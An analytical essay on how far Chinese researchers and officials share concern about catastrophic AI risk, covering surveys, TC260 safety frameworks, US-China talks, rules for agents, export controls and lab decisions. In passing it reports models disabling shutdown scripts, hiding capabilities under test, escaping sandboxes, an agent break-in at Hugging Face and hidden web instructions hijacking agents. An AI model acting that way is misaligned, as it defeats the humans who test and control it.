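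Zhou has put resources into work on frontier AI risk. In July 2025 his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In a companion report, researchers looked for early signs of these dangers in 18 leading models. Some of the laboratory's other safety work is less substantial. Logogram could see no fundamental difference between how developers train SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's supposedly safe-by-design model, and how they train an ordinary frontier model. Zhou now chairs a group at TC260, the standards committee. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

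Huang has moved from supporting a slowdown towards supporting stronger defences. In a mid-2025 interview, he still approved of the pause letter and claimed that it explained why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which Logogram finds implausible. But he also said that people should make stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubted that this would happen. It has not happened at the Beijing Academy, which has produced little safety research under him. Zhou shows more concern than Huang if the test is sacrifice, although Huang has talked publicly about superintelligence for longer.

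Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, worries most about systems that already exist. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as clever as humans. Instead, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers can't reliably predict or explain what neural networks do. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons and considered deepfake fraud more pressing. He has separately warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a will of its own, or what he calls subjective consciousness.

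These differences give only slight support to the cultural claim about form, because the scientists' idioms are Chinese but their proposals could have come from elsewhere. Huang's image is Chinese, since the word for "contradiction", *maodun*, is written with the characters for spear and shield. But Western technologists who want to speed up defensive technology make the same argument without that image. Zhang's focus on present failures would be familiar to many American critics of AI companies. Zhou introduced his diagonal soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph, and Elmgren suspects that METR's graph influenced him.

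### What Chinese researchers publish

Most scientists never sign a statement, so their papers may be better evidence of whether they share the concern. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its publication in May 2024, up from 6 a month in the preceding seven months, which makes roughly 130 papers in all.

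Concordia AI counted only papers and preprints that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI for scientific research. This left out much safety work on smaller models. The definition was otherwise broad, covering watermarks for AI-generated text, deepfake detection and a benchmark that tests for Chinese values such as harmony. Researchers at Tianjin University came closer to the subject of catastrophe by testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Alignment was the most popular topic, and few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally.

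The report also identified eleven key research groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors, who are usually the supervisors, on three or more of the papers. The previous edition listed thirteen groups under a looser rule. Eight of the eleven groups included someone with a major research honour.

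The rise doesn't show how worried anyone was. Researchers everywhere turned to large language models after ChatGPT, so papers on their safety would have multiplied even if safety's share of the total had stayed the same. A student may also study how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards because the problem is tractable and popular at conferences. One of Logogram's readers searched a map of world science by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese papers made up more than a tenth. Most of these clusters were on established topics such as resistance to adversarial attacks.

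Concordia AI has updated its report every summer since then, most recently in July 2026. It is the most useful source on Chinese safety research, but it isn't disinterested. It exists to promote the field, its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, and it co-wrote the Shanghai laboratory's framework.

### What researchers say when asked

A survey can reach people who would never attend a dialogue. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It compares answers by where respondents took their first degree. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Another asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

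| Median probability (%) | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome extremely good | 15 | 10 |
| Outcome on balance good | 30 | 25 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome on balance bad | 10 | 15 |
| Outcome extremely bad (for example, extinction) | 5 | 5 |

European researchers also gave extinction a median probability of 5 percent. The median among researchers educated in Asia was twice as high as in the other groups, which is the opposite of what both the strong and the weak claim predict. On the other question, they thought an extremely bad outcome exactly as likely as the North Americans did, and they were more hopeful about good outcomes. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent if a modest number of them change their answers. The safest conclusion is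 that researchers educated in Asia thought catastrophe about as likely as their Western colleagues did, and perhaps more likely.

Grace and colleagues also found that respondents educated in Asia expected powerful AI to arrive eleven years earlier than other respondents did. This could explain their higher estimate of extinction risk, since people who expect powerful AI sooner see less time to make it safe. If so, culture might still reduce their concern, but the earlier dates would mask the effect. Testing this would require comparing respondents from both groups who expect powerful AI at the same time.

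A bigger limitation is that "Asia" includes India, Japan and Korea as well as China. Many of the respondents had probably also left Asia. In another survey of AI researchers, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 265 respondents were originally from Asia but only 98 of all respondents lived there, so at least 167 of the 265, or 63 percent, lived elsewhere. That survey was about whether AI could have experiences, not about catastrophe, but it drew on much the same profession.

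Surveys of people who specialise in AI risk reach even fewer people in Asia. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, and of the 211 who gave a region, 17 were in Asia.

The best evidence for low concern comes from the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China who raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, said people thought it impossible or years away. The professor also said Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money."

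The same study found similar scepticism about an intelligence explosion in Germany and Britain, which weakens the case for a cultural explanation of Chinese doubts. One participant contrasted the European attitude with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Confucianism can't explain the doubts in Germany, and if Chinese and European researchers both doubt what Californians believe, the Californian belief is what needs explaining. Researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion can also still fear other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist with a capable model.

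Some Chinese experts accept the danger but don't think it is urgent. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Many Western officials would share this forecast.

### Few, senior and trained abroad

Defenders of the strong claim will reply that the signatories are a tiny, cosmopolitan elite. Only seventeen people working in mainland China signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements, and not all of them are scientists. Fu Ying, for instance, is a diplomat. *The State of AI Safety in China* calls the experts behind the red lines a "small but influential" group. China has many thousands of AI researchers, and the organisers presumably invited people they expected to agree.

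Many of the best-known figures also have strong foreign ties. Yao earned his doctorate at Harvard and taught at American universities for decades before moving to Tsinghua. Zhang Ya-Qin earned his doctorate in Washington and worked for Microsoft, and Zhou spent more than ten years at IBM in the United States. They quite possibly picked up the concern from colleagues there.

But accepting this reply means giving up most of the strong claim. Yao and the others were still Chinese after graduate school, and if a few years among American computer scientists are enough to overcome inherited values, those values may delay concern until someone hears the arguments, which is the weak claim, but they don't prevent it. A simpler possibility is that the arguments circulated mainly in English and people who worked abroad heard them first. A German who had never met anyone worried about AI would have been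 in much the same position as a scientist who stayed in China.

Foreign training doesn't explain all the cases either. Huang, Zeng and Tang Jie read foreign papers and met foreign scientists, as nearly every successful researcher does, but they trained in China, where all three took their doctorates. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, doesn't seem to have built his reputation in international AI safety circles. He first spoke publicly about frontier risk at the World AI Conference in July 2025, three months after he briefed the Politburo. According to Concordia AI, he warned that once AI was in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

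Evidence about younger researchers is thinner. Logogram says that many follow the debate about AI risk on X and other foreign platforms, but gives no figures. Several junior scientists have signed IDAIS statements, including Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University who leads a group working on alignment. However, Yang earned his doctorate in London, so his example does little to answer someone who discounts the views of scientists trained abroad.

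The papers are probably the best guide to the younger generation. In machine learning, students usually do most of the work and are listed as first authors, so 15 papers a month from mainly university groups implies that a fair number of students at Chinese universities were working on AI safety. Some may have chosen the topic because it worried them, others because their supervisor had a grant. A survey could separate the two by asking researchers who had studied and worked only in mainland China how likely they thought a catastrophe was. It would have to guarantee that neither their employer nor the party would see the answers, and that would be hard to make believable.

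## How official language changed as Chinese models improved

Official documents are even weaker evidence of private beliefs than scientists' signatures are. But the Chinese government has published texts on AI risk every year since 2023, so we can check whether their wording changed as Chinese models improved. If being near the frontier causes concern, warnings about loss of control should have appeared, or become much stronger, once Chinese models came close to it.

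### Three Septembers

TC260 published the three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. None is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) compares the second to the voluntary guidance of NIST, the American standards institute. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said the third was "not mandatory" but that regulators might use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

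TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts loss of control last in a long list of risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the "traditional social order". The official English text describes a risk that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". The Chinese is milder in Reuters' translation, published in the Straits Times, which says that AI competing with humans for control could not be ruled out. On the strategic reading, language meant for foreigners should be stronger. The English is stronger here, unlike in the first IDAIS statement, but the difference is small and a translator may have introduced it.

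The drafters had little idea what to do about this danger. They matched each class of risk with technical measures, and for ethical risks they proposed filtering training data to prevent discrimination and giving AI in key sectors good emergency controls. A developer would not learn from either measure how to handle a model that copies itself. Elsewhere TC260 recommended registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but did not say what the threshold was. The drafters were more practical about weapons. They warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training.

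A year later, version 2.0 of the framework described a more frightening scenario, in which AI might first undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0 also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the framework's governing principles. A commentary on the CAC's website, which Reuters cites, explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

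Version 2.0 also contained remedies. Sheehan and Singer point to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and a new appendix under which humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the discussion of existential risks was one of the most important changes. That discussion was still a small part of a document covering nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer note that controlling political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they didn't expect this to change.

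TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses loss of control partly in the present tense. According to its preface, AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimize and recursively improve themselves. The framework calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

The drafters also cite industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, models that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do, and models that broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their test scores. They list such behaviour among the inherent risks of AI models, alongside false output and weak safeguards. Version 1.0 gave no example of an AI that resisted control.

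In the framework's opening principles, TC260 now also says it will study agreed norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" and act promptly against dangers to human survival and development. The corresponding passage in version 1.0 mentioned only national security, the public interest and individual rights. But the paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

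The largest addition concerns AI agents, with an appendix on managing them that fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the appendix says operators should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a human approve risky operations, and revoke the agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentary calls version 3.0 a practical manual and 2.0 merely the legend of a map, but Geopolitechs had called 2.0 an "instruction manual" when it was new. Each version gives developers more to do, though compliance is still voluntary.

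The drafters seem to have written mainly for a Chinese audience. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released 2.0 at a thoroughly domestic event, although it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The framework had also led to Chinese technical standards. But the first two versions came with official English translations, and version 3.0 recommends the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a platform for international work. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi visited Washington, but every version has come out during cybersecurity week, so the date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose.

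### The leaders' phrase

The leaders' own words have changed much less. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to become more controllable, safer, more reliable and fairer, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2024), a report on managing AI risk. In July 2025, Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI. Xi told the same conference a year later that AI should "always remain under human control". On 19 November 2026, he told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

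Xue Lan's expert committee had used nearly the same phrase in 2021, but more senior officials now use it. No official as senior as the premier attended the Shanghai conference before 2024, according to Concordia AI. Li went in 2024 and 2025, and Xi went for the first time in 2026. Their attendance shows that AI has become more important to the leadership, but they may have come for the economic opportunities as much as for the risks. In his 2025 speech, Li also promoted AI as an international public good and offered help to poorer countries. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at that conference. One of the plan's thirteen points is about safety, and others cover infrastructure, data, energy use and help for developing countries.

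Party officials tend to repeat a leader's exact wording, because a change of wording can look like a change of policy. Version 3.0, for example, repeats the Politburo's April 2025 call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and adds that AI must always remain under human control. So when the same phrase appears in five official texts, four of them may only be repeating a decision made in the first. New wording, such as the "leap" in 2.0 or the shutdown scripts in 3.0, is better evidence that somebody has been thinking about the problem.

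### Talks with the United States

The two governments also discussed AI directly in Geneva in May 2024, and that November in Lima, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of the AI dialogue never took place, and the talks stalled until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Version 2.0 appeared during this gap, so Chinese drafters strengthened their warning when they had no official talks with Washington to prepare for.

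ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that changed many people's expectations of frontier AI, with putting safety "back on the bilateral agenda". The American side first spoke of misuse. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals.

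In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the change is not necessarily a concession to people who fear superintelligence, and a "superintelligence dialogue" may be about ordinary chatbots.

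In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they wanted humans to take part in every military decision that involves AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

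The agreement on military decisions concerns what commanders delegate to machines. A government could sign it to avoid an accidental war without believing that AI might ever escape its operators' control. The plan to compare tests is more relevant to loss of control. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that such discussions can reveal how seriously the other side takes a risk. If Chinese officials say that they take a danger "very seriously", the Americans can't just believe them, but a technical conversation often makes clear whether they have thought about the danger and worked on safeguards. By that standard, whom China sends to the dialogue matters more than what its leaders say about it, and it sent mostly diplomats to Geneva.

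### How close Chinese models have come

DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, and stronger Chinese models followed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment that, according to Reuters, belonged to the British government's AI Security Institute.

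It is harder to say how far these models are behind the American ones. The 2.7 percent gap in the 2026 Stanford AI Index is a March 2026 figure from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena's votes are a reasonable guide to which chatbot people prefer, but two models with equally popular answers can differ greatly in their ability to do a week's programming or find a flaw in a secure system. Fudan University also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Both statements can be true if a few months make a large difference. Bessent also had a reason to emphasize the American lead, since he said it was why China wanted to talk.

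Two other estimates cover only part of the question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measures how far open models (those anyone can download) lag behind closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough substitute for the one between China and America, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The British institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks.

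Comparing resources gives a different impression from comparing test scores. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies released 30, while private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States. The sources broadly agree that Chinese models have moved closer to the frontier but have not overtaken American ones. This account is precise enough to compare with the dates of the official texts.

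### Which came first

| Date | Official language | AI progress and outside events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021 | An expert committee's norms call for AI to remain under human control | ChatGPT is more than a year away |
| October 2023 | Xi's initiative calls for AI to be controllable | Eleven months after ChatGPT, two weeks before the Bletchley summit |
| September 2024 | Version 1.0 describes AI that copies itself and seeks power | Four months before DeepSeek-R1 |
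| April 2025 | The Politburo calls for monitoring, warning and emergency response | Three months after R1 |
| September 2025 | Version 2.0 adds a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on loss of control | Eight months after R1 |
| September 2026 | Version 3.0 adds self-improvement, real incidents and detailed advice on agents | Two months after the Hugging Face attack, one month after Kimi K3's escape |
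| November 2026 | Xi repeats the phrase on human control in Shenzhen; *Qiushi* publishes its warning about human survival | Chinese models remain behind American ones |

The first official wording about loss of control appeared four months before R1, which again counts against nearness to the frontier as the original cause. A defender of that explanation could reply that Chinese models had already been improving and that officials might have seen a breakthrough coming before the public did. This is possible for 2024 but not very plausible for 2021, when the expert committee was already asking for human control.

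The progress of Chinese models may still have influenced the later texts. Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative official discussion of the risks of open models, and Sheehan and Singer attribute this to the rapid spread of Chinese developers' open models. But the new passages on loss of control in Version 3.0 seem to owe more to events in America. Their examples don't name any models, but the case of AI breaking into real systems to improve a test score closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. So the wording seems to have followed the progress of the world's best models more closely than that of China's own.

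ChatGPT is a better candidate for the initial cause. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article about comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University connect the worry about major risks from frontier AI with the breakthrough in large language models. The timing also fits, since Xi announced his initiative within a year of ChatGPT's release. But China's first rules in response to such chatbots were mostly about content. ChatGPT can explain why officials suddenly cared about AI, but not why some of them began writing about machines that copy themselves.

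The Bletchley summit might help explain that, because one of its sessions was about loss of control, and China signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm. TC260 published version 1.0 ten months later. But Xi's initiative came before the summit, and version 1.0 says it implements his initiative. TC260 would probably have credited Xi whatever had influenced it, so this doesn't rule out Bletchley.

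The wording may show the scientific advisers' influence more clearly. Two of the dangers in version 1.0, AI that copies itself and AI that seeks power, were among the red lines that the IDAIS scientists had shown to officials in Beijing six months earlier. The framework also mentions AI that becomes self-aware, which was not one of the red lines, but Huang Tiejun and his colleagues had listed the "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of risk in 2021. This suggests that the drafters drew on a Chinese discussion as well as an international one, though conscious machines are so common in films that the drafters needn't have got the idea from Huang.

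The most plausible sequence is that ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject, advisers who were already worried supplied the specific fears, and the Bletchley summit drew more attention to both. Later incidents gave the drafters concrete examples.

If the strong cultural claim is right, catastrophic risk should be missing from official texts or appear only as borrowed wording. A reader could plausibly have dismissed the single sentence in 1.0 as borrowed, but that is harder with 3.0, because its drafters cite incidents and give practical advice. If the weak claim is right, China should warn later than comparable Western countries. This fits the fact that Britain put loss of control on an international agenda ten months before TC260 wrote about it. But Chinese developers were also behind in 2023, and worried scientists had been publishing mainly in English, so a delay of this length needs no cultural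 explanation.

### A "governable" technology

Chinese officials sound calm even when they write about human survival. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as "a powerful but governable technology", while the American debate has focused on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, thinks experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

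Chinese language about AI risk seems calmer than American language partly because the comparison is between different kinds of speakers. A Chinese standards committee will sound calmer than an American researcher who has just resigned in protest. Guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, also sounds calm, because people who write advice on managing a risk have to assume it can be managed. Chinese scientists also signed the IDAIS statements, which are not calm.

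If the remaining difference were a cultural style, we would expect the Chinese texts to contain something from the older traditions. The best candidate is the appendix on agents in version 3.0, but ordinary cybersecurity practice explains it well enough. OhmyNews compares the appendix to a personnel system, in which an agent is hired, given limited authority, supervised and finally retired. This resembles the Confucian idea that a person becomes good by filling a role. But cybersecurity engineers everywhere give accounts as few permissions as possible and cancel them when they are no longer needed. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, and it released version 2.0 together with China's national computer emergency response centre.

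Better evidence suggests that the tone comes from the party-state. Party officials often speak of "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst outcome so that it never happens. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, applies this to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. He complains that researchers treat AI as an ordinary social risk and asks them to imagine an AI "Chernobyl accident". His remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and redundant systems. The text of 3.0 also promises twice to hold the "bottom line" of safety. Bottom-line thinking treats disaster as a serious possibility while implying that a competent state can prevent it.

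The party also has a political reason to sound confident. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. An official can hardly announce that AI will soon be too powerful for the party to handle, even if he believes it. A defender of the cultural explanation could trace bottom-line thinking to the classical advice to think of danger in times of safety, but that would mean the heritage leads officials to prepare for catastrophe, the opposite of what the strong and weak claims say it does.

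Some of the difference is a real disagreement about what matters most. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority based its ranking on a forecast. Su and Jia argue that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons overlook how differently the two technologies work, and that a Cold War comparison leaves out every country except China and the United States. People can answer these arguments with evidence, and Western critics of AI doom make similar ones. OhmyNews sees a deeper divide, arguing that Americans fear technology escaping humans while China fears it escaping the order of the state and society. It points out that 3.0 lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. So did 1.0, but 3.0 also describes models that refuse to shut down, so its drafters evidently fear both kinds of escape.

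The disagreement is hard to measure because the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is used loosely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes between a system no longer working according to its rules or people's wishes and humans losing the ability to manage it. Officials use the term even more broadly. Framework 2.0 warned of loss of control over knowledge about weapons, meaning that terrorists might get it. In May 2026, Chinese regulators listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning as a security risk of AI agents, a use that could cover an agent deleting the wrong files.

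Officials could mention loss of control more often each year while worrying less about catastrophe, if they increasingly used the term for everyday failures of AI agents. The principle on loss of control in 3.0 gives this possibility some support, because its only example is the behaviour of agents. The preface counts against it, because the drafters ask there whether the technology as a whole will outrun human control and do not claim to know the answer.

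## Whether the language has changed conduct

In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. A Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) cites this as evidence that China can delay a technology when officials think its governance has fallen behind. Waiting was a real sacrifice for companies already behind their competitors, but the rules dealt mainly with what chatbots said.

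China's government can therefore make its AI industry wait. If officials feared losing control of AI as much as they feared objectionable chatbot output, they should sometimes make a company wait for that reason too, but the strategic reading predicts that they won't.

### Rules for agents

Much of China's rule-making in 2026 concerned AI agents, and a craze for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running them, gave it momentum. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, describes how in March millions of people connected OpenClaw to Chinese models and let it do everyday tasks. According to AI Safety in China, the national computer emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the program into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security, which feared that OpenClaw would spread misinformation, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster)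 that got more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

These are ordinary security worries, and they also dominate most of the measures that the government took or planned that year.

| Measure | Main target | Legal force in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TC260's AI Safety Working Group (March) | Safety of AI products in use | None of its own; it drafts standards |
| Policy on AI agents (May) | Agents that malfunction, leak data or fall to hackers | Government guidelines, not a law |
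| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Agent applications; no text yet | Will bind companies once issued |
| Export controls on AI (October) | Transfer of advanced AI abroad, including tools for cyberattacks | Registration binds; bans and licences are a draft |

In the May policy, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and say that users should keep the final decision. Both measures would help against an agent that was slipping out of control. But when the state-media outlet Huanqiu explained the policy in its commentary *为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩?*, the dangers it mentioned were mistaken trades, badly scheduled equipment, leaked personal data and hacking.

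The three bodies also want the industry to grow. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the policy as part of "AI plus", the drive to put AI into every industry. About two weeks earlier, the government had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), this is a sign that Beijing now regards agents as a strategically sensitive industry.

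The planned mandatory standard could become much stronger evidence. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) puts "Basic safety requirements for agent applications" first in a list of 29 mandatory standards to be written or revised. Companies would have to obey this standard, whereas they may ignore TC260's framework. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. But the notice only instructs officials to organise the drafting, ask for comments and keep to the timetable. The word "applications" suggests that the standard will cover products in use. If so, it might not apply to a model that escapes during testing, as Kimi K3 did.

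Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group, wants to anticipate frontier risks, but the group's immediate work is more routine. TC260's priorities for 2026 include grading the security of AI applications, protecting personal data, and the safety of agents and of chatbots that imitate people. None of them mentions loss of control. Zhou's deputies include officials from the emergency response centre and a research institute of the police ministry, who deal with hackers and criminals. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that the country's first national standards on AI security also focused on current harms, and it found no explicit mention of frontier risks in TC260's guide to AI emergencies that September.

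A group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a model law that would require developers to take measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. If enacted, it would be close to the binding rule that could refute the strategic reading. But it is still an academic proposal, and Geopolitechs observes that many academic debates on AI governance seem to have little influence on policy.

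### What the export controls control

The export controls look more like a sacrifice. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aims included ensuring "that AI remains under human control". According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranked among the world's leaders. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, so the rules would cover more Chinese products as the industry grew.

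But the controls restrict who receives the technology. They would not stop a company from training a model of any size and running it all over China, however the model behaved. The government also promises easier treatment, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI, which is the hardest kind to recall. These choices suggest that runaway AI is not the ministry's main worry.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the export catalogue has lately served as a list of technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. In July, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether talk of export controls came from worry about AI's behaviour or about leaking know-how. The October draft mostly fits the worry about leaking know-how.

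China's proposed export controls include some measures against dangerous misuse of AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Exporting tools that find software vulnerabilities would require a licence. A severe enough attack on a power grid or hospitals could kill many people, so these measures are relevant to catastrophic risk, though most of the attacks they might prevent would be smaller.

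The bans and licences were still in draft on 20 November, when the American law firm Akin wrote about them. Exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies. In ChinaTalk's view, these registrations will give Beijing data for deciding what to license. The US government has used similar controls, placing Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls in June and later lifting them, according to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* (2026).

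### A two-week delay and a filtered model

Companies have given up more than the government has required of them. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and change the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

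Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, supports part of this account. It states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and 78.0 for the best American model in the same table. Z.ai calls the capability "emergent", which suggests that it arose by itself, but Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. These claims are consistent if only the speed of the improvement was a surprise.

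The two-week delay was a small sacrifice for Z.ai. The weights are now public, and the model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explained that people who download such a model can remove its safety controls. The delay still gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. These are sensible steps for a company that expects more hacking, but a company that thought its model might cause a catastrophe would not have released it after two weeks.

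In October, Moonshot AI made a more lasting sacrifice by removing cyber-related material from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (The Indian Express) that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal cyber test, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. If they are right, Moonshot deliberately gave up some performance in a way that is harder to undo than a safeguard that tells the model to refuse. Someone with the weights could still retrain the model on hacking material, but they would have to supply that material themselves.

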